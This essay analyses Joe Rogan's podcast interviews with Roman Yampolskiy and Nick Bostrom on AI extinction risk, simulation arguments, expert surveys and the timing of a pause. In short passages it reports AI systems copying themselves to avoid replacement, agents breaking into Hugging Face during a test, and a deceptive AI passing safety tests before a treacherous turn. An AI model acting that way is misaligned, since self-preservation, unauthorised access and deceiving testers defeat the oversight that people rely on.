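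## 2025: Yampolskiy tells Rogan that extinction is nearly certain

Rogan invited Yampolskiy because the interview with Fridman had frightened him, as he admitted in the last minute of episode #2345, so he was half persuaded before they began. Speak's automatic transcript, which covers two hours and 14 minutes, is unedited and garbles many words (p(doom) comes out as "PDO"), but the argument is easy to follow.

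Going by the timestamps, the two men spent about 65 minutes on AI and its dangers, 25 on whether we live in a simulation, and 45 on other things, including quantum computers, fame, protesters who block roads and Warren Buffett's diet. These figures are rough because Rogan often drifts from one subject to another and back. They spent perhaps 15 of the 65 minutes on the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence.

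### Whom to believe

Rogan began at 0:17 by saying that what people tell him about AI depends on how much money they have in it. He said that people with AI companies tell him life will get cheaper and easier, but then he hears someone like Yampolskiy and wonders why he believes him. Yampolskiy replied that Rogan was wrong about the companies, because their leaders are all "on record as saying this is gonna kill us".

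These two claims conflict. If the people with the most money at stake say AI will kill us, money can't be what makes people optimistic. Rogan seemed to resolve this by deciding that the companies were insincere. At 8:55 he said he felt "gaslit" by people who claim they can control AI, and that he didn't think they believed it themselves. As evidence he cited a chatbot that had supposedly copied itself to other servers to avoid being replaced. This was a loose account of tests in which researchers deliberately set up such situations.

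Yampolskiy thought stock options help people to be optimistic about AI. He said he would probably accept $100 million to become a laboratory's safety director, though not because it would be the right decision. A financial interest is a good reason to discount what someone says about AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also doesn't explain the views of people like Tobias Baumann, who study these risks and are still far more hopeful than Yampolskiy.

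After Yampolskiy said that a 30% chance of everyone dying is "a little too much", Rogan pointed out that Yampolskiy's own figure was about 99.9%. Yampolskiy called this "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely". That changes the meaning of the number, because Rogan was talking about the chance that everyone dies. A person could be certain that permanent control is impossible and still expect to live.

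Yampolskiy made this point himself at 25:13, when he said that people could lose control and be "quite happy", like animals in a very good zoo. Rogan didn't ask how that fitted with the 99.9% figure. At 2:08:51 Rogan referred to our chance of getting out of this as 0.0001%, a thousand times smaller than the 0.1% implied by his earlier figure. Yampolskiy didn't dispute the new number either, but said it was really the chance of "me being wrong about my proofs".

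Rogan never asked what the proofs were. At 11:34 Yampolskiy told him that his work had received great reviews, that nobody had published a refutation, and that he had challenged other researchers to show the problem is solvable. He gave the calculation about a system that makes a billion decisions a minute, but didn't mention the halting problem, or that he and Brcic had marked his proof about explicit control as not rigorous in their own survey. Rogan accepted the calculation and went back to stock options.

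They also discussed competition with China. Rogan thought every country would feel obliged to build the technology because its enemies might get it first. Yampolskiy agreed that this makes sense in the short term, since better AI will win wars, but he said nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. His answer depends entirely on control being impossible. If careful developers had even a moderate chance of controlling a superintelligence, it would matter a great deal who built it.

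### How an AI would do it

At 14:18 Rogan asked how AI could destroy the human race. Yampolskiy listed some standard answers, such as breaking into nuclear facilities or using synthetic biology, but dismissed them as uninteresting. His reason, as he had told Fridman, was that he can't predict what a superintelligence would do. He repeated his comparison with squirrels, adding that they couldn't work out how to control us even if somebody gave them more acorns.

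This answer is honest, but it contains nothing a listener can check. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a similar objection to extinction predictions in general when they made headlines in September 2026. She argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, or it starts to resemble a religious one.

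Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News how extinction might happen. He could easily imagine a smarter and more strategic AI tricking somebody into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps he thought this would probably fail. The parts of a virus have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature, he said, and one mistake ruins the whole thing.

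Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence would choose another method. But if he never has to defend a particular method, no discovery about how hard these methods are can lower his estimate, whereas a biologist can at least examine Larsen's scenario.

Rogan also suggested that humans might exist to create a better form of intelligence. Yampolskiy said that some people have given up on control and now discuss what a worthy successor to humanity should be like, such as whether it should enjoy poetry. He said he wasn't ready to decide whether his family's killers should like poetry. He returned to the subject at 1:06:21, admitting that someone who considered the whole universe might not think humans were special. He called his preference for humans "the last bias you're still allowed to have" and said he would keep it.

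By 20:40 Rogan was alarmed and asked, "Why are you freaking me out right away?" He said that they could stop there, since they had already covered "the whole thing". He also said that he had tried hard to believe the optimists but couldn't. Yampolskiy replied that he wished they were right and wanted somebody to find the mistakes in his papers.

### Fates other than extinction

Rogan asked Yampolskiy what he sees when he is alone at night and worried, and Yampolskiy described three levels of risk. The first is that people lose the work that gives their lives meaning, which he calls ikigai risk, after a Japanese word for a reason to live. He complained that everyone talks about an unconditional basic income and nobody about "unconditional basic meaning". The second is extinction. The third is that an AI keeps people alive in a state so bad that they would rather be dead.

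When Rogan asked for details, Yampolskiy said that surgeons sometimes treat children with severe epilepsy by removing half of the brain, or by disconnecting that half and leaving it in the skull. He compared the disconnected half to a prisoner in permanent solitary confinement, with nothing coming in or going out, and said there are digital equivalents. He said only that an AI could do such a thing, and the comparison, though horrifying, is not evidence of how likely that is.

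He suggested two reasons why it might happen. A psychopath or a doomsday cult could give an AI cruel goals, although he doubts that anyone could control the system well enough. Or a future superintelligence might severely punish everyone who had not helped to create it, so that people alive today would help out of fear. This argument is widely known as Roko's basilisk. Yampolskiy called it "retrocausality", meaning an influence on the past, although people would actually be responding to their present beliefs about the future. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing anyone would no longer help to bring it about, so the threat works only if people expect it to punish them anyway.

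Rogan had imagined a milder outcome, in which a dominant AI might reduce us to a subsistence life and then leave us alone because we would no longer be a threat. Yampolskiy couldn't rule this out. But he said that we destroy an ant colony to build a house even though we don't hate the ants, and that an AI might similarly heat or cool the planet to suit its computers.

The comparison with ants explains how an indifferent AI could kill us, but it isn't evidence that one would. Yampolskiy had already described two ways for people to survive without being in control, in the zoo or in torment, and he had just granted that Rogan's milder outcome was also possible. He needs a reason to put the combined probability of all three below 0.1%, and Rogan didn't ask him for one.

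### Rogan's "not yet" again

At 36:38 Rogan brought up the simulation hypothesis, which he knew Yampolskiy accepts. Yampolskiy's argument for it was shorter than Bostrom's. He argued that we already have fairly realistic virtual worlds and may soon have conscious artificial agents. If both become cheap, ordinary people will run billions of simulations, so most such agents will live in virtual worlds. He didn't mention the possibility that almost no civilisation gets that far, which is odd because he expects ours to be destroyed.

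Rogan first objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to waste so many resources on simulating us. Yampolskiy answered that we don't know what resources exist outside the simulation, which might run on something like a mobile phone. He suggested that the simulators might want entertainment or be testing which Starbucks coffee sells best. They might also be studying how to do AI research safely, in which case they would run many simulations of "the most interesting moment ever", when a species is about to invent both intelligence and virtual worlds. He doubted that we live at such a moment by coincidence.

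This argument has some force, but less than it seems. Roughly 100 billion people lived before us and about eight billion are alive now, so about 7% of everyone born so far lives at this supposedly special moment. If simulators recreate only the present, everyone they simulate lives now. Finding ourselves here would then favour being in such a simulation over being in the original history by a factor of about 14. But we have no idea whether simulators would be interested in this period, and in a simulation of all human history, the same 7% of people would live now.

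Rogan then raised the objection he had put to Bostrom six years earlier, that the technology may be inevitable but "hasn't been done yet" (39:35). Yampolskiy granted that this was possible but thought it statistically much less likely. Rogan repeated that there must be a moment before the invention, and asked why we shouldn't assume we live in it, when we can trace computers from MS-DOS to the present.

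Yampolskiy told Rogan to consider 15 billion years instead of 30 years. He imagined a multiverse in which civilisations had already created simulations billions of times. This is a larger version of Bostrom's remark about other planets, and it rests on weaker evidence. Seven minutes earlier, Yampolskiy had said that nobody can verify most multiverse theories by experiment.

Yampolskiy's next reply was better. Even if someone had simulated those 30 years, he said, "it would look exactly like that", and Rogan would still see where the technology started. This addresses Rogan's mistake of treating the visible history of computers as evidence that we are not simulated. Rogan briefly seemed to follow, and imagined a game that came with its own Newton and Leonardo da Vinci. Yampolskiy added that the players would need only memories of such people. But Rogan soon moved on to a 9,000-year-old skeleton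 from Somerset.

At 50:54 Rogan asked himself why he was so reluctant to accept that we live in a simulation. Yampolskiy guessed that Rogan was afraid nothing would matter in one. Rogan said no, and repeated that there has to be a moment before simulations exist. At 1:55:22 Yampolskiy said he would be "really surprised" if this was the real world. Rogan, whose view had not changed since 2019, answered that he was "not on board with that" and gave the same reason again. Yampolskiy replied that time itself, and so the difference between before and after, may exist only inside our simulation, but that reply assumes we are in one.

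### A promise to simulate the interview

Yampolskiy had also made an argument that Bostrom did not use with Rogan. "I can commit right now to run billion simulations of this exact interview," he said at 37:36, and concluded that Rogan was probably in one of them. He said this would place Rogan in a simulation "retrocausally", and admitted that half the people who hear the argument think it is the dumbest in the world.

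Yampolskiy's promise can't move anyone into a simulation, because making copies later doesn't change the original. It could only give Rogan evidence about whether he is already in one. But every simulated Yampolskiy would make the same promise, so Rogan is just as likely to hear it in the original interview as in a replay. The promise can therefore matter only by making it more likely that someone will run the replays.

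How much that matters depends on how we deal with uncertainty about the number of replays. Let $p$ be the probability that anyone will run them and $N$ the number they would run. One method is to decide first how likely the replays are, and then apply Bostrom's indifference principle in case they happen:

$$P(\text{simulated}) = p \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

A different method, similar to the one in Teruji Thomas's paper, uses the average number of replays for each original interview, which is $pN$:

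$$P(\text{simulated}) = \frac{pN}{pN+1}$$

Suppose Rogan initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will run a billion replays, and the promise raises this to three in a million. By the first method, his probability of being in a replay rises from 0.0001% to 0.0003%, so he can still be almost certain that he isn't in one. A thousand replays would give nearly the same result as a billion.

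By the second method, the average number of replays rises from 1,000 to 3,000, and the probability that Rogan is simulated rises from 99.90% to 99.97%. The promise again makes almost no difference, because Rogan should have been nearly certain that he was simulated before Yampolskiy made it. It makes a substantial difference only if the starting chance is tiny. If that chance is one in a billion and the promise triples it, the probability by the second method rises from 50% to 75%.

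Even tripling the chance is a generous estimate. Yampolskiy can't run a single simulation of this kind, and he gave up nothing by making the promise. A serious commitment would limit his later choices, for example by putting money into a trust that could pay only for the replays. The recording also captures what the two men said but not most of what they were thinking, so nobody could reproduce their minds from it alone. If Rogan disliked the idea, he could have promised to spend his own fortune preventing the replays.

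Yampolskiy's views on AI make the promise even less credible. He expects a superintelligence to wipe us out, probably before anyone has simulated the interview a billion times. A machine that nobody can control might run simulations, but it would have no reason to keep his promise. So the promise is evidence in principle, but Rogan had good reason to ignore it.

### Merging with the machines

After discussing the simulation, they returned briefly to AI before a long digression. Rogan wondered whether superintelligence explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Perhaps the aliens all disappear into their computers. Yampolskiy pointed out a problem for his own position. If superintelligences tend to spread and gather resources, we might expect to see a wall of "computronium", matter turned into computers, coming towards us. "But we don't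 see it," he said at 1:07:29. "So maybe I'm wrong."

It was one of the few times in the episode that he volunteered evidence against his own position, and Rogan moved on. We see no sign of expanding superintelligences, which suggests that they are rare nearby. But this could be because intelligent life is rare, or because nothing has had time to reach us, so it is weak evidence about what would happen here.

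At 1:34:29, after more than 20 minutes on IQ, wealth, fame and protests, Rogan suggested that people could avoid extinction by connecting their brains to computers through implants such as Neuralink. They could then become part of the superintelligence while they were still useful to it. Yampolskiy asked what a human would contribute and whether the person would simply disappear. "So it's like extinction with extra steps?" he said, and Rogan agreed.

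Yampolskiy is open to some implants. He said he might use a removable device that improved his memory, just as he uses AI for particular tasks every day. But he objects to giving an AI direct access to the brain, because a hacker could use that access to cause pain and the system could read the user's thoughts. When Rogan asked whether even the memory aid was a slippery slope, Yampolskiy agreed that it was, but said that people may have to take part or become irrelevant.

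Rogan also hoped that a superintelligence would be kinder than people because it would not have inherited the ego, greed and tribal loyalties that evolution gave us. Yampolskiy answered at 1:48:44 that AIs might still compete. Like us, the first superintelligence couldn't be sure that a more intelligent successor would care about its values, so it might try to stop anyone from building one.

This doesn't fit well with his earlier claim at 15:25 that superintelligences would endlessly create better ones, so a safety mechanism would have to work at every level forever. If the first superintelligence has good reason not to create a second, the process might stop there. That would be little comfort to people who had already lost control, but it would weaken the claim that no safety mechanism could keep up.

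Rogan also hoped that an AI would recognise human flaws and rise above them. Yampolskiy replied that greater wisdom might not help us either, because a machine that cared only about preventing suffering could conclude that the surest way to do so is to end all life.

### The last half-hour

At 1:56:30 Rogan asked Yampolskiy how he sleeps. "Pretty well, actually," Yampolskiy said, because he finds a lot of it funny. He used to collect accidents involving AI but stopped when there were too many. In one, a system told "call me an ambulance" began calling the user Ambulance. He concluded from the collection that a system with one job fails at that job, while a general system can fail in many areas at once. This is a reasonable explanation of why general systems are harder to test, though his example was harmless.

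They then discussed a man who had proposed to a chatbot even though he had a partner and a small child. Rogan thought an AI might not need violence, because it could offer people such attractive companions that they stopped having children. Yampolskiy compared these companions to artificial sweeteners, which imitate something we evolved to want and make it stronger. He said the extreme case is wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. Rats that could do this by touching a button lost interest in everything else.

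A slow decline of this kind is easier to imagine than an attack by unknown means, and it doesn't require a hostile AI. But people could see it happening over decades, and some would resist, as Yampolskiy had said the Amish do with other technology. It therefore lacks what makes his main argument so frightening, the possibility that a single failure could leave no second chance.

At 2:06:11 Rogan said he had come in wondering whether he would feel optimistic at the end, and he didn't. He compared humanity to people on a wave that is heading for the rocks. Asked what anyone could do, Yampolskiy said it was not too late. He said the leaders of the large laboratories are young and rich, with decades of comfortable life to lose, and could agree not to build a superintelligence. He also supported laws that would force companies to spend on lawyers what they now spend on computers. Chinese leaders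 might slow down too, he said, if they felt sure that America was not trying to use the technology to dominate them.

Yampolskiy finished by proposing a prize for anyone who finds a way to make superintelligence safe. He compared it to Bitcoin, which he said works as a trillion-dollar prize for hackers and must be secure because nobody has claimed it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a successful hacker would prove his method by taking the money, while Yampolskiy admitted that a safety mechanism is very hard to judge. He suggested relying on a leading journal and 30 top experts. An unclaimed prize also wouldn't show whether the problem was impossible or just unsolved.

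Rogan was already worried about AI, so the conversation didn't convert him on that subject either, but Yampolskiy gave him a stronger reason to worry. The Effective Altruism Forum post *joe rogan on ai safety* describes how Rogan talked about the subject for roughly 12 minutes in episode #2331, about a month earlier. He was appalled by a provision in a US budget bill that would have prevented regulation of AI for ten years.

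### Do AI leaders all say it will kill us?

Yampolskiy's first factual claim was that the leaders of AI companies are all on record as saying that AI will kill us. Rogan didn't question it, but it is false as stated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the danger. Yampolskiy also contradicted himself almost at once by putting the leaders' estimates at around 30%, since someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of disaster thinks we will probably survive.

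Many prominent people in the field do make the weaker claim that AI *could* kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that the people building AI earnestly believe this. He adds that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their concern, but their private fears are not on record.

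Yampolskiy made a similar slip near the end, when he cited a letter in which thousands of computer scientists said AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He may have had in mind the 2023 statement that Yoshua Bengio and others signed, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Someone could sign that without thinking AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

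### What surveys of researchers show

At 14:04 Yampolskiy said that surveys of machine-learning experts were giving a 30% chance of doom. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys on this question, and its lead researcher writes in the group's *FAQ* that she conducted them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the latest results available when Yampolskiy spoke, from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

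One version of the question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Yampolskiy's 30% was nearly twice the mean and six times the median.

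The 2024 round is closer to his figure but still well below it. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, seven months before the episode came out, but did not publish them until September 2026, so Yampolskiy could not have cited them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Nearly three-quarters therefore gave a lower figure than the one Yampolskiy attributed to experts in general.

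These surveys also have weaknesses. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers for the 2024 round. About 10% (2,052) replied, and 1,580 of the replies were usable. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled.

Average estimates can depend greatly on who is asked. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* had a particular interest in the subject, and their average estimate before it began was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. Individual estimates also vary widely, and people often aren't estimating the same thing. Yampolskiy had quoted Geoffrey Hinton to Rogan as saying "fifty fifty". In 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable,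 but that nobody knows how to estimate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for the same period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher figures.

| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
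| AI Impacts, 2023 round | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | Within a decade | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
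| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Extinction | Within a century | 99.9% |

The outcome being forecast matters as much as the period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a major disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Someone can think such a disaster more likely than not and still consider extinction very unlikely.

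Researchers also expected more time than Yampolskiy suggested. He told Rogan that prediction markets and people at the top laboratories put human-level AI two or three years away. In the 2024 round, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in 2016 had given 2061, so the forecasts have moved towards Yampolskiy's view. But when asked about automating every occupation, the 2024 respondents gave 2098, which suggests that none of these dates deserves much weight.

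He was more accurate when he said that developers worry mostly about immediate problems. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

### Would a chief executive who stopped lose the job?

At 13:13 in the episode, Yampolskiy told Rogan that if one chief executive declared the research too dangerous and stopped it, investors would withdraw their money and replace him immediately, and the company would continue as before. Rogan called this logical.

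In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he was open to slowing down, and that Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development; neither lost his job.

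So a chief executive can pause some of the work. But both companies meant to resume, and both had just suffered embarrassing failures, which made a pause easier to defend to investors. Yampolskiy was talking about someone who gives up the research for good while competitors carry on. Nobody at a leading company has tried that, so his prediction could still be right.

Yampolskiy's own best example suggests that chief executives are harder to replace than he claimed, at least when they want the company to keep growing. At 1:10:16 he reminded Rogan that OpenAI's board, which was supposed to protect its safety mission, had tried to remove Altman and failed. A chief executive who wanted to stop might lose the support of his staff and investors.

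The proposal Yampolskiy made at the end of the episode largely avoids this problem, because if every laboratory stopped together, investors would have no competitor to move their money to. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 about the pace of AI progress over the next five years, 34% wanted it to be faster, 34% wanted it to be slower, and 29% preferred the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a later survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys may have asked different people different questions, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much opinion has changed.

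## 2026: Bostrom returns and talks about AI

Rogan opened episode #2525 by recalling his discussion with Bostrom about the simulation, which had taken up the second half of their 2019 interview. This time they talked mostly about AI. They spent much of the first hour on work, purpose and longer lives, which Bostrom had written about in *Deep Utopia*. Nobody explained what superintelligence or alignment meant until about an hour and 19 minutes in.

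Newcomers may have found this order confusing, because people will have to find a purpose in a world without jobs only if someone builds a superintelligence and it turns out well. Listeners waited more than an hour to hear what that would involve, whereas extinction had come up almost at once in Yampolskiy's interview. But the order suited Bostrom's argument that the risk of building a superintelligence may be worth taking, since listeners can't judge that without some idea of what they would gain.

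### What Rogan thought "aligned" meant

At about 1:28 Rogan took "aligned" to mean that the AI companies agreed with one another. The word has a similar meaning in business and politics. In AI research it describes how a machine relates to the people who make it, so a company with no competitors could still have an alignment problem.

Bostrom separated the technical problem of getting an AI to do what someone intends from the question of who decides what it should do. If five companies agreed on every detail of how a superintelligence should behave, their agreement would be useless unless at least one of them knew how to make a machine behave that way. And if one company solved the technical problem, it could use a machine that was aligned in the technical sense to seize power over everyone else.

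This misunderstanding was easier to clear up than the one in 2019, because a single distinction is enough. Rogan had also touched on a real issue. A company that expects its competitors to carry on has a strong reason not to slow down, so whether the companies agree affects how long any of them can spend on the technical problem.

### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, but he does not advocate a pause. He sees value in a brief one at the right moment, but fears that a pause could become permanent. He also sees the deaths and suffering that would continue during a pause as a reason against it. Yampolskiy opposes building a superintelligence at all.

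Bostrom's figure of 65 million deaths a year is about 3,100 every 25 minutes, close to the 2,977 people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a working paper from earlier in 2026, he gives a slightly lower figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

The arithmetic is right, but a delay would cause all these deaths only if a superintelligence would have prevented every one of them. On the paper's own assumptions, nearly six million people a year would still die after a successful launch. The paper also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched, whereas treatments would take time to reach everyone.

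### The heart patient's choice

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contains the calculations behind Bostrom's case. In it, he rejects a comparison Yampolskiy has made between building a superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. Bostrom thinks we are more like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

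Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live. A superintelligence would rejuvenate everyone, so that they died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today. About one person in 1,400 would die each year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching the machine now has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

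$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true whenever $x$ is below about 97%. The limit is so high because people would gain so many years of life. If they gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

If the risk is 99.9%, as Yampolskiy estimates, people would live an average of 1.4 more years after a launch, so by Bostrom's calculation, too, we shouldn't build the machine. The two men disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can reduce it.

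Most people would not accept a 97% chance of death for a very long life, and Bostrom recognises that few would even accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He adjusts for this with estimates from health economics. On his middle estimate, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, which lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only to about 93%.

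Caring less about distant years makes far more difference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in much of the paper, the long life is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. In many of his calculations, he also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which raises the limit to 72%.

The first hour of the episode bears on that assumption. If life without work were only half as good as life is now, the undiscounted limit would still be 94%, because 1,400 years of that life would be worth more than 40 years of the present one. But with the 3% discount, the launch would leave people worse off even if it carried no risk. So whether people could find a purpose in Bostrom's future matters a great deal to anyone who discounts distant years at that rate.

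### How long to wait

The choice between now and never ignores the possibility of waiting until a launch is safer. Bostrom therefore also works out the delay that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here $t^*$ is the best delay in years, $p_0$ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and $r$ is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is $m_0$ before the launch (1 in 40) and $m_1$ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the fraction inside the brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

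Suppose the risk today is 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, to 45% after one year. Waiting that year improves the chance of a successful launch by about five percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in the meantime, and about half of them would have survived a launch today, so waiting costs a little over one percentage point. As the risk falls, another year of research gains less and costs more, until waiting is no longer worthwhile. These are the formula's results for a starting risk of 50%:

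| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, people die while they wait for a machine that is hardly any safer, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary.

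When the starting risk is lower, the formula usually gives little or no delay as the best choice. If the risk is 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, it gives an immediate launch unless research reduces the risk by at least 20% a year. Nobody knows how fast research would reduce the risk, and there is no agreed way to measure this, so the formula can't give a launch date. It is more useful for showing what a person must believe to favour a long delay.

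Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even when the risk is 95%. In the model without discounting, this happens only if research makes practically no progress, so waiting would gain nothing. A 5% chance of 1,400 years is an average of 70 years, which is more than 40. The recommendation follows from the assumptions, but Häggström is surely right that hardly anyone would want to act on it.

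### When a pause would help

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligence exists, and then to slow down. Before that, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they could run the superintelligence under restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and hardly any progress after that.

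A pause would therefore do the most good when the system is ready but not yet in general use. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, it should last for months or a few years. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and being ready to slow down before deploying it. This can involve going faster than developers otherwise would. In one scenario where the capability would normally take five years, he finds that launching after 1.3 years is sometimes best.

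Tests during the pause could help determine how long it should last. Bostrom supposes that the risk when the system first becomes available could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. The first test takes place once research has cut the risk by a fifth, which lowers the average to 40%. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk. If the system passes, the average falls to about 24%, and if it fails, the average rises to about 64%. Decision-makers can launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

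This assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. But an AI preparing what Bostrom himself calls a treacherous turn would pass every test, and each pass would make people more confident about launching it. The paper's tests are therefore better at finding accidental faults than hostile intentions.

Studying the system could also be dangerous. Two days after the episode appeared, Hugging Face disclosed the attack that OpenAI later traced to its own agents, which were taking part in a test. In Bostrom's models the risk of an AI catastrophe arises only at launch, so a system that researchers are still testing can't cause one. He does consider that death rates might rise during this period, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, and finds that the best pause would then be shorter. But if the danger comes from the system being tested, launching it quickly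 doesn't remove the danger, and that would be a reason to build the system more slowly.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If it exempts national security, AI work may move to the military, with more secrecy and less public oversight. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly afterwards.

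One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, calls most of this list a straw man. Bostrom had posted the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, there himself. The commenter accepts that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but doubts that one in 2026 would be. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of the 14, so the list shows that a pause could fail but not that it probably would.

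The harm he describes depends on who pauses. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, because that pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the leading companies are at most a few months apart, which leaves little time. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the big computing centres were idle.

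A government ban could last longer, and might remain in force after it had served its purpose, especially if it came from a political movement against AI rather than a technical judgement. Bostrom thinks an international ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Strict enforcement might lead towards worldwide tyranny, while lax enforcement would leave development to the states least willing to cooperate.

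Bostrom explains how a temporary pause might never end by describing a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always finds a reason to wait another minute. Leaders might likewise put off a launch each time the date arrived. He admits that competition would probably prevent this unless a single company or international body controlled the technology. So he most fears a pause in which everyone stops together, which is the kind Yampolskiy wants.

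We can use his simplest model to see how much the fear of a permanent pause should count. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk, and a one-year pause would halve it. Launching today gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life. Pausing gives them about 1,230 if the pause ends after a year, but only 40 if it becomes permanent. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 9%.

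That limit would be much higher if the pause removed more risk. If the starting risk is 80%, halving it in a year adds more than 500 years of life expectancy, and the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 69%.

Bostrom would have reason to fear a permanent ban even if he counted future generations, because he has long regarded the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe. His own "Astronomical Waste" implies that the daily death toll matters much less when future generations are counted.

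### Whose interests count

Many of the objections on LessWrong were to the person-affecting perspective. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, pointed out that people alive today want more than a long and pleasant life. They may want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Another commenter compared Bostrom's perspective to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the perspective is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth studying separately. His earlier papers had taken the opposite approach and focused on the long-term future, and he asked whether his critics would condemn those as well. He said he had also planned to analyse the timing from the long-term perspective, but had put it off for future work that "might never get done".

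This is a reasonable defence of a philosophy paper, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share. It is less convincing as a defence of the paper's presentation, because the abstract likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification, although the comparison leaves out everyone who might be born later.

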